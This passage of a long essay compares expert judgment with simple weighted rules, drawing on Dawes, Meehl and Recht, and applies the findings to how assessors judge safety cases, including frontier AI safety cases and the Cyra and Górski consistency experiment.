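| Company B, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate outperformed the assessors in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run at Company B. In the two samples from Company B, the assessors' overall ratings were hardly more accurate than random weights that changed with each candidate. The best-fitting weights look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same candidates.

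The assessors may also have known things about the candidates that the seven ratings left out, such as their work history, but this didn't make their overall ratings more accurate than a plain sum of the seven. All the methods used the assessors' own ratings, so the difference must have arisen when the assessors combined them. But the criterion was itself a supervisor's opinion, and the best correlation in the table was only 0.40.

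### Why the weights matter so little

Dawes shows why random weights can work with an example of two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, measured on the same scale. One person thinks Y is twice as important as X and uses X + 2Y, while another thinks the opposite and uses 2X + Y. Their totals still correlate 0.80, because a case that is high on both cues gets a high total from both people, and a case that is low on both gets a low one.

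When cues correlate, totals that weight them differently become more alike. If the standardized cues X and Y correlate at r, the totals 2X + Y and X + 2Y correlate at (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), which is 0.93 when r is 0.5. Students with high test scores also tend to have good school grades, so two formulas with very different weights will put most students in nearly the same order. Psychologists call this a flat maximum because accuracy hardly changes as the weights move away from the best ones.

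The sum of several weak cues also predicts better than a typical one of them. Suppose three cues each correlate 0.30 with the outcome and 0.20 with one another. Their sum correlates with the outcome at 0.90 / √(3 + 6 × 0.20), or about 0.44. If the three cues were copies of one another, their sum would do no better than a single cue, at 0.30. Correlation between cues makes the choice of weights less important, but it also reduces how much each new cue adds. Dawes uses the same formula to show that equal weights must do better than random weights do on average, because averaging many random sets gives equal weights.

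A weighted sum of the cues can predict an outcome well even when the outcome is not itself a weighted sum. In the ellipse task, experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and greyness. They multiplied these properties in pairs and added the products, so the effect of each property depended on the other two. Participants learned the correct value after every trial, and their estimates reached a correlation of 0.84 with the correct values. An equally weighted sum of the three properties reached 0.97, because a higher score on any property raised the value whatever the other two were.

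Someone still has to choose the cues and know which way each one points. Dawes thinks that experts are good at this but bad at combining quantities of different kinds. He gives the example of two applicants to graduate school. The first has 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and a grade average of 3.3, and the second has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants mostly have GRE scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0. Measured as fractions of these ranges, the first applicant's scores are 0.83 and 0.30, and the second's are 0.60 and 0.70. With equal weights, the second applicant comes out ahead, by 1.30 to 1.13. Adding the raw numbers would put the first applicant ahead, because the grades would hardly count. Few people do this rescaling accurately in their heads.

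A very crude rule can predict well if it gets the direction of each predictor right. Dawes and a colleague predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. In a sample from Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, and only two of the 30 happy couples did. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with their ratings of their own happiness, although neither count was a significant predictor alone.

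### Where equal weights fail

A simple rule can become useless if someone gets the direction of a cue wrong. If two cues X and Y are equally important and vary equally, reversing Y changes the total from X + Y to X − Y, which is uncorrelated with the correct total. Nobody is likely to mistake an incomplete hazard list for a sign of safety, but the direction of other features of a safety case is less clear. A long list of open defeaters might mean that the system has many problems or that the reviewers were thorough.

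The choice of weights can also matter a great deal when cues are negatively correlated. In the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, the two totals become uncorrelated when X and Y correlate at −0.8. This could happen with safety cases if developers had fixed budgets and those who spent the most on testing spent the least on hazard analysis. Assessors who disagreed about which activity mattered more would then rank the cases quite differently.

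Equal weights also perform poorly when one cue matters far more than the others. If only one of three uncorrelated cues predicts the outcome, an equally weighted sum correlates 0.58 with that cue, or 0.38 if there are seven cues. People find such tasks difficult too. Karelaia and Hogarth report that judges' weights matched the right ones at 0.91 when all the cues deserved equal weight, but at 0.80 when each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Equal weights would have matched perfectly in the first kind of task, but they can easily do worse than the judges in the second.

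A sum is also a compensatory rule, meaning that strength on one cue can make up for weakness on another. The shuttle's ratings of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60 add up to 2.45. A shuttle with a doubtful hazard list, rated 0.45, and perfect ratings on the other two subclaims would get the same total. For students this is usually reasonable, since a hard worker with a middling test score may do well. But subclaims may not make up for one another.

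### Inconsistency and disagreement

An inconsistent judge reaches different verdicts on the same facts at different times. Dawes lists context effects and irrelevant details among the causes. Disagreement between judges is a separate problem, since two consistent judges can still disagree.

Suppose one assessor of the shuttle gives half the weight to the hazard list and a quarter to each of the other subclaims. A second assessor gives half the weight to the tests. Both accept the same three ratings and approve any system that scores at least 0.80. The first assessor's total is 0.84 and the second's is 0.76, so the first approves the shuttle and the second rejects it. Each would make the same decision if they saw the file again a year later. Each has an R_s of 1, and in the lens model their disagreement would appear as a difference in G if one set of weights were closer to the right one.

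A model of a judge removes that judge's inconsistency but not the disagreement between judges. Models of these two assessors would disagree about the shuttle just as the assessors do. Using a single rule for everyone removes both inconsistency and disagreement in how ratings are combined, but assessors can still give the same subclaim different ratings.

The evidence for inconsistency within one person comes mainly from studies that model judges separately, as Goldberg did. Karelaia and Hogarth's average consistency of 0.80 also describes individual judges. A consistency below 1 is not always a fault, because a weighted sum can't reproduce a sensible exception to a rule, even if the judge always applies it. A cleaner test is to show a judge the same case twice without saying so. Kaufmann and Wittmann list one study that included 60 such repeats, in which nine physicians estimated the probability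 of heart disease from patient profiles.

Yu and Kuncel's results do not separate inconsistency within each assessor from disagreement between assessors. Each company used between 23 and 30 assessors, who saw only about 9 to 14 candidates each on average. That was too few to measure any one person's accuracy, so the researchers pooled the assessors. The pooled ratings could have looked just as inconsistent if each assessor had used fixed weights that differed from the others'. The distinction matters to a regulator because a developer's result would depend partly on the day of the review if assessors were inconsistent, and on who did the reviewing if they disagreed.

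### Building a rule without outcomes

An equal-weight rule for the shuttle would need only the three subclaims, a direction for each and a common scale. A judge model would need an assessor's ratings and verdicts on many past safety cases, but no record of how safe the systems turned out to be. Dawes recommends such rules when no outcome data are available. He wanted to admit graduate students who would flourish in their profession, something he could not define well or measure until at least 20 years after they finished their doctorates. He could still name several things that probably went with it, such as intelligence and past accomplishment, and add them up.

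He also describes a case in which officials used a rule of this kind. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they expected to stop an attacker more reliably. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that these bullets would cause worse injuries, and both sides brought in ballistics experts. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They wanted it to stop an attacker, limit serious injury and protect bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each of these goals. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the goals equally. The city council adopted the bullet selected by this rule, which was rated better than the existing one for both stopping power and injury.

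The council's approval settled the dispute, but it didn't test whether the ratings were accurate. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, so the choice of weights mattered less than it may seem. For every other bullet, some alternative was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on at least one of them.

In the studies of students, patients, firms and managers, the researchers could build equal-weight models and models of the judges without outcome data. They needed outcomes only to show that these models predicted better than people. None of these tasks involved a safety argument, although Cyra and Górski have run an experiment that did.

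R_s is the only one of the five terms in the lens model equation that a researcher can calculate without outcomes. A regulator could therefore measure how consistently an assessor turns ratings into verdicts, and could raise that consistency to 1 with a judge model. The gain in accuracy would depend on G and R_e, which the regulator would not know. If the assessor's weights were unrelated to which systems turn out to be safe, G would be zero and the perfectly consistent model would do no better than chance.

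## The conditions on which the advantage of rules depends

Consistency alone does not make a rule accurate, so the advantage of rules must depend on something more. Recht argues that statistical rules beat intuition "almost by definition" once people agree to judge predictions by their average score over many cases and to require identical predictions for cases with identical recorded features.

### Why the group's rate is the best forecast

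Suppose forecasters state a probability that each prisoner will violate parole. A common way to score each forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the prisoner violates parole and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the prisoner violates parole and 0.81 if he does not.

Recht sorts the cases into groups whose recorded features are the same. Let q be the share of a group that goes on to violate parole. Everyone in the group gets the same p, so the group's average score is

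q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so the best forecast for every man in a group is the group's violation rate. The overall average is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size, so forecasting each group's rate also gives the best possible overall average.

Of the 25 men with the lowest totals in Burgess's study, 19 offended again, a rate of 0.76. If the low total is the only information recorded about these men, a forecast of 0.76 for each of them gives an average score of 0.18. A forecaster who is certain that all 25 will reoffend gets a worse score, 0.24, despite being right about most of them.

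The argument also works for other ways of scoring. Suppose a regulator counts approving an unsafe system as 50 times worse than rejecting a safe one. If a share q of a group of similar systems is unsafe, the average loss is 50q from approving them and 1 − q from rejecting them, so the regulator should approve them only if q is below 1/51, or about 2%. Once the regulator has chosen the weights, the best decision for each group depends only on the share of its systems that are unsafe. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best procedure.

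The advantage of rules depends heavily on the requirement that identical records get identical predictions. A psychiatrist who had noticed something that Burgess did not record could have given different forecasts to men in the same group, and correctly picking out the six who stayed out of trouble would have earned a perfect score of zero. But differences between forecasts worsen the score when they are unrelated to the outcomes. If the psychiatrist forecast 0.56 for such men on some days and 0.96 equally often on others, the average score would rise from 0.18 to about 0.22. In general, varying the forecasts within a group improves the score only if their covariance with the outcomes is more than half their own variance. Departing from the group's rate therefore helps only if the expert knows a fair amount that the record leaves out.

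### How much this explains

Recht's argument shows that some rule is at least as good as any expert who works from the same recorded features and treats identical records alike, but it doesn't show which rule. A rule that gave every prisoner a 10% chance of violating parole would satisfy all his conditions but would predict badly.

Burgess could not have used the ideal rule either. His 21 yes-or-no factors can combine in 2²¹ ways, or more than two million, and he had about 3,000 men. Most combinations would have had no men in them, so he could not have calculated a rate for each. By adding up the points, he reduced the two million groups to 22 possible totals and treated men with quite different histories as if they were the same. This worked because the factors mostly pointed in known directions and because the exact weights mattered little, which Dawes described as the flat maximum. So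 the decision theory explains why experts cannot beat the best rule on these terms, but it does not imply that crude rules will succeed. Their success depends on facts about the cues and about how inconsistent people are.

Nobody can calculate the best forecast until the outcomes are known, so a forecaster has to assume that new cases will resemble old ones. Recht considers this the most worrying limit in practice, because populations change faster than people update their rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. Medical risk assessments, he reports, may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within a few years. If the new cases are nothing like the old ones, experts have no advantage either, because their experience also comes from old cases.

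His other conditions are a short list of possible outcomes and data in a standard form. "Will this shuttle injure someone in its first year?" meets the first condition, unlike "What could go wrong with this shuttle?" The condition on data has become easier to meet since 1954, and Recht mentions that language models can now process electronic health records. But the data may still contain too few useful features, or so many that no pattern is stable, and he knows of no very effective way to handle missing entries.

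### The broken leg

Meehl knew that an expert may notice something that the rule leaves out. In his best-known example, which Recht retells, an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows about it will rightly put the probability near zero instead of 90%.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot such exceptions, but he wanted someone to record how often they were right. When a clinician says that a patient is different, or that he feels surer than usual, Meehl advised checking how often he had been right when he said so before, and ignoring him if that was less often than the actuarial table.

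Meehl gave a more practical answer in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He pointed out that people mostly have to use their heads because there is no formula. When a formula exists and they disagree with it, he wrote, they should overrule it if the reason is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very rarely.

Overruling a rule's yes-or-no predictions raises accuracy only if the rule is wrong about more than half of the cases the expert picks out, because each reversal either corrects an error or creates one. If the rule is right 90% of the time, the expert has to find cases in which it errs at over five times its usual rate. A broken leg easily meets this standard when the rule predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but a vague sense that something is off probably does not. The standard is lower when overruling guards against a much worse kind of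 error. A regulator who considers approving an unsafe system much worse than rejecting a safe one might reasonably let an assessor turn approvals into rejections on weaker grounds, but not rejections into approvals.

The evidence suggests that experts overrule actuarial predictions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that clinicians who were free to depart from these predictions saw too many exceptions, and turned more correct predictions into wrong ones than the reverse. Melton's counsellors, some of whom saw the equation's forecast before making their own, fit this pattern, if only weakly. The 1989 review left open whether clinicians would outperform the actuarial method if they overrode it only rarely, as Meehl had recommended in 1957. The evidence therefore counts more against free use of overrides than against rare use.

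Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give a reason to treat Meehl's two examples differently. They regard recognising that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and cite doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar diagnosis. But they find that people, including experts, are poor at telling their correct intuitions from their faulty ones. On this view, an expert's claim that "this one is different" should be considered, particularly if the expert can name the difference, while "I am surer this time" should count for very little. An assessor who discovers that the developer changed the shuttle's braking software after the tests has found something like a broken leg. Mere unease about the developer is not such a finding, though it may be a good reason to look for one.

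### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who often settled on a good plan without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt as sure as before that he understood each candidate.

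They concluded that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular incidents revealed the signs they were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. People who forecast share prices or distant political events have plenty of practice but hardly any valid cues. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

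People can also be skilled at some tasks in a job and less skilled at others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. A safety assessor's skill could vary in a similar way. If the assessor queries a calculation in a hazard analysis, the developer's engineers may confirm within days that it is wrong, so the assessor can learn to spot such mistakes. But the assessor may get no clear answer for years about whether the whole file justified putting the shuttle on the road. Skill at spotting mistakes in calculations could easily make the assessor overconfident about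 judging the whole file.

Kahneman and Klein think rules have a clear advantage when cues are weak, because people have trouble detecting them and using them consistently, and when cues are nearly perfect, because people still have lapses of attention. The second reason is why automatic trains suit airports. They place most of the studies in Grove's meta-analysis among the cases with weak cues. Their account doesn't fit neatly with Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that models of judges helped most when the outcome was predictable. In the lens model, perfect consistency raises accuracy by G · R_e · (1 − R_s), so for a given match (G) and consistency (R_s), the gain is larger when the cues are strong (high R_e). Weak cues favour rules only if they also make people less consistent or lead them to use the wrong weights.

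### Feedback that misleads

Practice can make judgment worse if the feedback is misleading. Robin Hogarth called environments with such feedback "wicked". Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected many of them and made his predictions appear correct.

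A more common problem is that people see the results of only some of their decisions. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise their 1978 model of how people become confident in poor judgment. An employer sees how the people he hired turn out, but seldom learns how the people he rejected would have done. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants could do a job well, and that a manager hires 100 of them on an impression with no validity. About 80 will succeed, so the manager sees a success rate of about 80% but never learns that about 720 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have succeeded.

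The success rate in this invented example comes from the base rate, the share of all applicants who are suitable. Einhorn and Hogarth identify two other influences, the selection ratio and the effect of being hired. The selection ratio is the share of applicants whom the manager accepts. If the manager has even slight skill, hiring only the top few will produce a better record than hiring half the applicants. Being hired also has an effect, because training and encouragement may raise the 80 successes to 90, and the manager may take credit for choosing well. Einhorn and Hogarth found that overconfidence could arise and persist under a wide range of such conditions. People add to it by seldom looking for evidence against their own judgment.

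The same thing could happen to the shuttle's assessor. If 49 of every 50 systems that reach the assessor are safe, someone who approved them all without reading their safety arguments would be right 98% of the time. If approval came with a speed limit, the record might look even better. When the assessor rejects a system, the developer will probably change or abandon it, and nobody will find out whether the original was safe. A rule fitted to past outcomes would have the same problem. A parole table, for example, lacks outcomes for men who were kept in prison, because they had no chance to violate parole.

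When outcomes are missing, professionals may have to learn from each other's reactions. In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, Meehl (1973) complained that his colleagues in psychiatry greeted good and bad arguments with the same friendly attention, so nobody learned to tell them apart. At one conference, he and the presiding psychiatrist took a patient's vivid hallucination of an armed Klansman as evidence of schizophrenia. A nurse objected that she had had an imaginary companion as a little girl, and the others listened respectfully. Meehl believed that people at a neurology conference one floor below would never have tolerated such an argument. He presented this as clinical impressions and meant it to provoke, so it is weak evidence about meetings in general. But it suggests that years of review meetings can teach participants little unless somebody is willing to say which arguments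 were bad.

### What a safety assessment would need

Kahneman and Klein set out five conditions for building and using an algorithm, which overlap with Recht's. For a regulator to expect the advantage that Meehl found, and to be able to confirm it, a safety assessment would have to meet roughly these conditions:

- The assessor chooses from a short list of verdicts, such as approve, restrict or reject.
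- Assessors rate the same cues in every safety case, and the regulator has good reason to think that the list of cues covers what matters.
- Someone can later establish reliably whether a verdict was right, which is seldom possible for safety cases because serious accidents are rare and rejected systems never run.
- There are many earlier cases similar enough to count together, and the new system resembles them.
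- The technology and its surroundings change slowly enough that the rule does not go out of date before anyone can check it.
- The rule is worth the cost of building it and of paying people to supervise it, including the cost of keeping them alert, since operators tend to become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

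## How assessors judge safety arguments now

Few safety assessments meet all of these conditions, and assessors mostly combine the evidence in their heads. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, calls this engineering judgement, or "informal inference from complex evidence". An assessor may know the details of a design, the methods its developer used, how the developer organised quality assurance and what the tests found. On its own, none of these comes close to proving that the system is safe, so the assessor has to weigh them together.

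Strigini expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding mistakes in a design or an analysis, because people are good at noticing signs that something is wrong. Omissions are harder to find. He has least faith in the last step, in which the expert judges from mixed evidence how likely the system is to fail. He regards this as statistical inference done by intuition, which experts in other fields have often done badly.

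### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases how they become confident in a case. They had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years. Nine had worked on cases for cars, six for defence, and others for rail, nuclear power, aviation, mining or medical devices. Sixteen had reviewed colleagues' cases and 14 had written cases, but only eight had been auditors and five had approved a case. The interviews therefore show more about how engineers check arguments before submission than about how an outside body reaches its verdict.

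Diemert and colleagues did not ask whether the methods were holistic in Meehl's sense, so the last column below is an inference from what the practitioners described.

| Method | Practitioners who described it | How they reach an overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 | By impression, often after discussion |
| Defeaters | 12 | By impression, after writing down doubts and answers |
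| Checklists | 9 | Mostly by impression, after looking for gaps |
| Checking each step of reasoning | 5 | By impression, one step at a time |
| Quantitative methods, on a real system | 2 | By a formula |

Review is the most holistic of these methods. One practitioner thought a big open discussion between the authors and several reviewers was the best way to gain confidence in a case. Another worried that people rely too much on peer review. A discussion can bring out facts that a single reviewer would miss, but it is still holistic judgment.

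Five practitioners described a stricter review, in which the reviewer checks at each step of the argument whether the lower claims support the one above. Holloway and Wasson have turned this into a procedure called iTest. For each step, the reviewer asks whether it is properly stated, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether its conclusion is justified. A reviewer who did this for the shuttle might notice that none of the three subclaims covers worn brakes. The reviewer forms many small impressions instead of one large one, but still has no rule for combining them.

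Defeaters also help reviewers find problems. One practitioner's organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When its staff first searched systematically for reasons to doubt the argument, they found about 25 problems they had missed, and about a dozen were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Strigini's view that experts are good at finding faults when they look for them.

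Practitioners had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, whereas established methods such as failure modes and effects analysis come with guidance on when the analysis is complete. They also disagreed about whether to leave answered defeaters in the final argument. An author can often reword a claim as a defeater, which makes it easy to inflate the number of doubts the developer appears to have answered. A regulator could make the method partly mechanical by rejecting any case with an unanswered defeater, but someone would still have to judge whether each answer was good enough.

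Checklists come closest to the fixed list of cues that a rule needs. Practitioners took them from standards, such as UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, or from their own organisation's experience, and mostly used them to check that a case addressed every topic it should. A tick therefore meant that the shuttle's developer had discussed wet roads, but it was little evidence of whether the discussion was convincing.

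Reviewers can also work from lists of common errors in reasoning. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease published a taxonomy of fallacies in system safety arguments. In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (2011), Cyra and Górski consider such lists effective for finding certain kinds of flaw, but point out that they don't address how strong or valid the evidence is.

Only six of the 19 practitioners said they had used a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system. Fourteen had used one to communicate with managers and other stakeholders, and eight to fix problems in the case. A rule that produced verdicts would therefore replace only part of what these practitioners do, and perhaps not the part they value most.

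The counts are rough. Diemert and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks and asked open questions, so someone who uses checklists every week may not have mentioned them. Two analysts labelled what each person had said, and they agreed on 57% of the detailed labels when working separately and on 97% after discussing them. People who discuss a safety case in a review meeting may likewise agree much more afterwards, whether or not they have moved closer to the truth.

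### Why practitioners distrust numbers

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive one. Most of the critics had never applied such a method to a real system. The two practitioners who had were the supporter and one whose opinion was unclear.

Their main complaint was that nobody knows whether the methods work. Some added that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because a manager who knows little about assurance cases may trust it. Others thought a few numbers could not capture everything that matters in a case. One imagined telling a regulator he was 86% confident that a system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Another doubted that engineers can turn even a good understanding of their own processes into reliable figures.

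Clinicians made similar complaints about formulas, but Meehl could answer them with the studies he had reviewed. Advocates of quantitative methods for safety cases have no such studies, so the practitioners' distrust is more reasonable than the clinicians' was.

But some of the complaints apply equally to impressions. Nine practitioners said that confidence assessment is subjective, and one asked whom to trust if two people put in totally different numbers. Those two people could disagree just as much without numbers, and it would be harder to notice. For example, two assessors who rate the shuttle's tests 0.60 and 0.80 know what to discuss, but they might never find out that they disagree if both just wrote that the tests are "broadly adequate".

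Ten practitioners had trouble interpreting the results and could not say whether a confidence of 0.82 is enough to deploy a system, or whether raising it to 0.87 would make a difference. A regulator could close this gap in the methods by setting a threshold in advance. An assessor who judges by impression also applies some threshold, but doesn't have to state it.

The most common barrier was extra work, which 13 practitioners named. One method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, needs four numbers for every element at the bottom of an argument and three for every element above. The shuttle's top claim and three subclaims would need 15 numbers, and an industrial argument with 500 elements would need at least 1,500. The extra work is a strong objection to elaborate methods but a much weaker one to the kind of rule that Dawes recommended, which would use only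 the assessor's three ratings.

Twelve practitioners blamed poor guidance. They found the research papers hard to follow and didn't know which method suited which problem. One complained that standards require a safety case without explaining how to assess confidence in it. Seven mentioned safety culture. An assessment takes effort and may reveal problems that need more work, so some organisations would rather not do one.

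The one practitioner who supported using numbers had found that experts give more useful probabilities when they react to a starting figure, even an arbitrary one, than when they have to produce their own. But people tend to adjust too little from a starting value, according to Strigini's survey of the psychology. Experts who began at 0.5 could therefore reach different estimates from those who began at 0.9, even with the same evidence. The practitioner's experience shows that the experts found the task easier, but their answers could still be biased.

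Even so, eight practitioners thought that assessing confidence should be mandatory, and another eight thought it should be recommended. Many of those who did not think it should be mandatory took that view because no method except review is widely accepted.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have fewer agreed criteria. Standards in the car industry and aviation set out how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no equivalent for frontier AI and no standard guidelines on how developers should assess confidence. Each developer therefore had to decide for itself how much assurance was enough.

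The top claim of a safety case usually calls for a yes-or-no answer. In the example that Barrett and colleagues examine, the claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. They expect executives to make the decision, some of whom may have a limited technical background, so they advise using pictures instead of text to show how much confidence the case deserves. They also recommend that outsiders search the case for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument.

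Barrett and colleagues tried using language models in place of human experts in the Delphi method, in which experts usually make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The models estimated probabilities for individual claims at the bottom of an argument. The researchers hoped that these estimates would be easier to reproduce and inspect than those of human experts. The estimates serve as cues, and someone still needs a way to combine them.

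Reproducible ratings can also be wrong. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives the example of a technique that always reports medium confidence. Everyone who used it would get the same result and learn nothing about the argument.

### How consistent the judgments are

When the outcomes that experts predict are too rare to show how accurate their predictions are, Strigini suggests checking whether the experts are at least consistent, since inconsistency is a reason to doubt their predictions.

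Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Strigini describes a 1976 experiment in which expert engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before it collapsed. Their predictions formed two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside both groups' 95% confidence ranges. The engineers in each cluster agreed with several colleagues and were still wrong.

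Cyra and Górski measured consistency on arguments like those in a safety case. They had designed a method in which an assessor rates each basic element of an argument on two scales. The decision scale has four values: acceptable, tolerable, opposable and rejectable. The confidence scale has six, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". A formula then converts these ratings into numbers and combines them into a rating of the conclusion. Cyra and Górski ran the experiment to find the best conversion.

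They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who had a good background in logic and attended a two-hour lecture on such arguments. They divided the students into three groups, each of which worked with one kind of argument:

- In alternative arguments, each line of support could establish the conclusion by itself.
- In complementary arguments, each premise covered part of the conclusion, and the students also chose how much weight each premise deserved.
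- In arguments from necessary conditions, the conclusion failed if any premise failed.

Each student received five short arguments. For each argument, the researchers supplied ten sets of randomly chosen ratings for the premises or lines of support, and the student rated the conclusion for each set. Each student therefore made 50 judgments, then repeated ten of them, selected at random.

Cyra and Górski discarded some questionnaires because they were incomplete, the answers seemed unreasonable, or one student had cheated on the repeated questions. They analysed the remaining 24, of which eight concerned alternative arguments, ten complementary arguments and six necessary conditions. They used the root mean square difference, which gives large differences extra weight. A value of 1 equals one step on the scale, such as the step from "tolerable" to "opposable".

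| Kind of argument | Student's first and repeated ratings: confidence | Student's first and repeated ratings: decision | Student and formula: confidence | Student and formula: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Complementary | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Necessary conditions | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The students were quite inconsistent, even though they only had to combine ratings that someone else had supplied. The shuttle's argument is closest to the group with necessary conditions, where repeated decisions differed by 0.87 of a step. The figure would be the same if about three-quarters of the decisions had moved by exactly one step and the rest had not changed. A move from "tolerable" to "opposable" would turn a hesitant approval into a hesitant rejection.

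The formula's results differed from a student's ratings by about as much as the student's repeated ratings differed from each other. Cyra and Górski consider this the best result their data allowed, but a better formula might have come closer. Suppose each rating is the student's settled opinion plus a random slip. Two ratings then differ by two slips, while a formula that reproduced the settled opinion exactly would differ from a rating by only one, making the root mean square difference smaller by a factor of √2. For confidence in alternative arguments, that difference would be about 0.73 of a step, compared with 1.06 for the actual formula. For decisions about necessary conditions, it would be 0.62, close to the actual 0.66. The remaining differences may be due to the form of the rules or to disagreement between students, since Cyra and Górski fitted one formula to each whole group.

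### What the experiment leaves open

Cyra and Górski, like the researchers who built judge models, tuned a formula to people's judgments. But Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist and estimated the weights from the data, whereas Cyra and Górski fixed the form of their rules beforehand and used the judgments only to choose the number each word stood for.

A more important difference is that Goldberg could check the models against the patients' later diagnoses, while the students' arguments had no known correct ratings. Cyra and Górski use "accuracy" to mean agreement between their formula and the students. In lens model terms, the repeated judgments give some information about consistency but none about how well the students' reasoning matched the truth. If the students all gave too much credit to weak arguments, the formula would reproduce that error. Strigini warns of this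 danger in imitating experts without strong evidence that they are good at the task.

Dropping the unreasonable answers may also have made the formula look better than it was. Some students, for instance, said they were highly confident in accepting a conclusion after learning that its premises should be confidently rejected. Excluding such people makes sense when calibrating a formula, but those who remain will agree with it more.

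Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, call the results encouraging but raise several objections. Cyra and Górski fitted and tested the formula on the same data and do not mention checking it on new data. Students may judge arguments differently from experienced professionals. The five arguments of each kind may not represent those in real cases, and people may generally misjudge those five.

The small number of arguments is probably a more serious problem than the double use of the data. Cyra and Górski fitted only six constants for each kind of argument and had at least 300 judgments to fit them to, so chance slips by the students can't have distorted the result much. But 300 judgments about only five arguments are weak evidence about other arguments. The experiment also doesn't show whether real assessors would be more consistent than these students because they know the subject, or less consistent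 because they must also produce the ratings themselves from hundreds of pages of evidence.

Diemert and colleagues recorded practitioners' opinions but did not give any two of them the same safety case to judge, so their study also does not show how often two assessors would agree. The practitioners who called confidence assessment subjective evidently expect disagreement.

### A survey of experts, and the missing comparison

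Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found empirical assessments of only two. One was Cyra and Górski's experiment, and the other was a survey by Nair, Walkinshaw, Kelly and de la Vara. In Nair and colleagues' technique, an assessor answers a fixed series of questions about each item of evidence, and a formula combines the answers.

They showed 21 safety experts a presentation of the technique and asked whether using it would make assessments of safety evidence more accurate. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway give two reasons for discounting the result. People who have just watched researchers present an idea may give the answer they think the researchers want. The experts also had no data on the technique's accuracy, so they could only guess.

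In Nair's survey, 13 of 21 experts expected a quantitative technique to improve accuracy, but 13 of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues later interviewed disliked such techniques in general. Nair's experts had just been shown an explanation of one particular technique, which may account for some of the difference. Neither group's opinion shows how accurate the techniques are.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that advocates of these techniques need evidence from controlled experiments or historical studies, because a worked example with a plausible answer proves very little. Eight years later, Diemert and colleagues also called for controlled experiments and asked researchers to report how much effort each method takes.

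Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, has since developed Certus, a method meant to address some of the practitioners' complaints. Assessors express their belief in a claim in words such as "very high", and a small formal language specifies how these beliefs combine on the way up the argument. He evaluated Certus with a case study and with analyses of properties such as stability, sensitivity to changes in the inputs and ability to handle large arguments. A useful method needs these properties, but a method with all of them could still give poorer verdicts than an assessor's overall impression.

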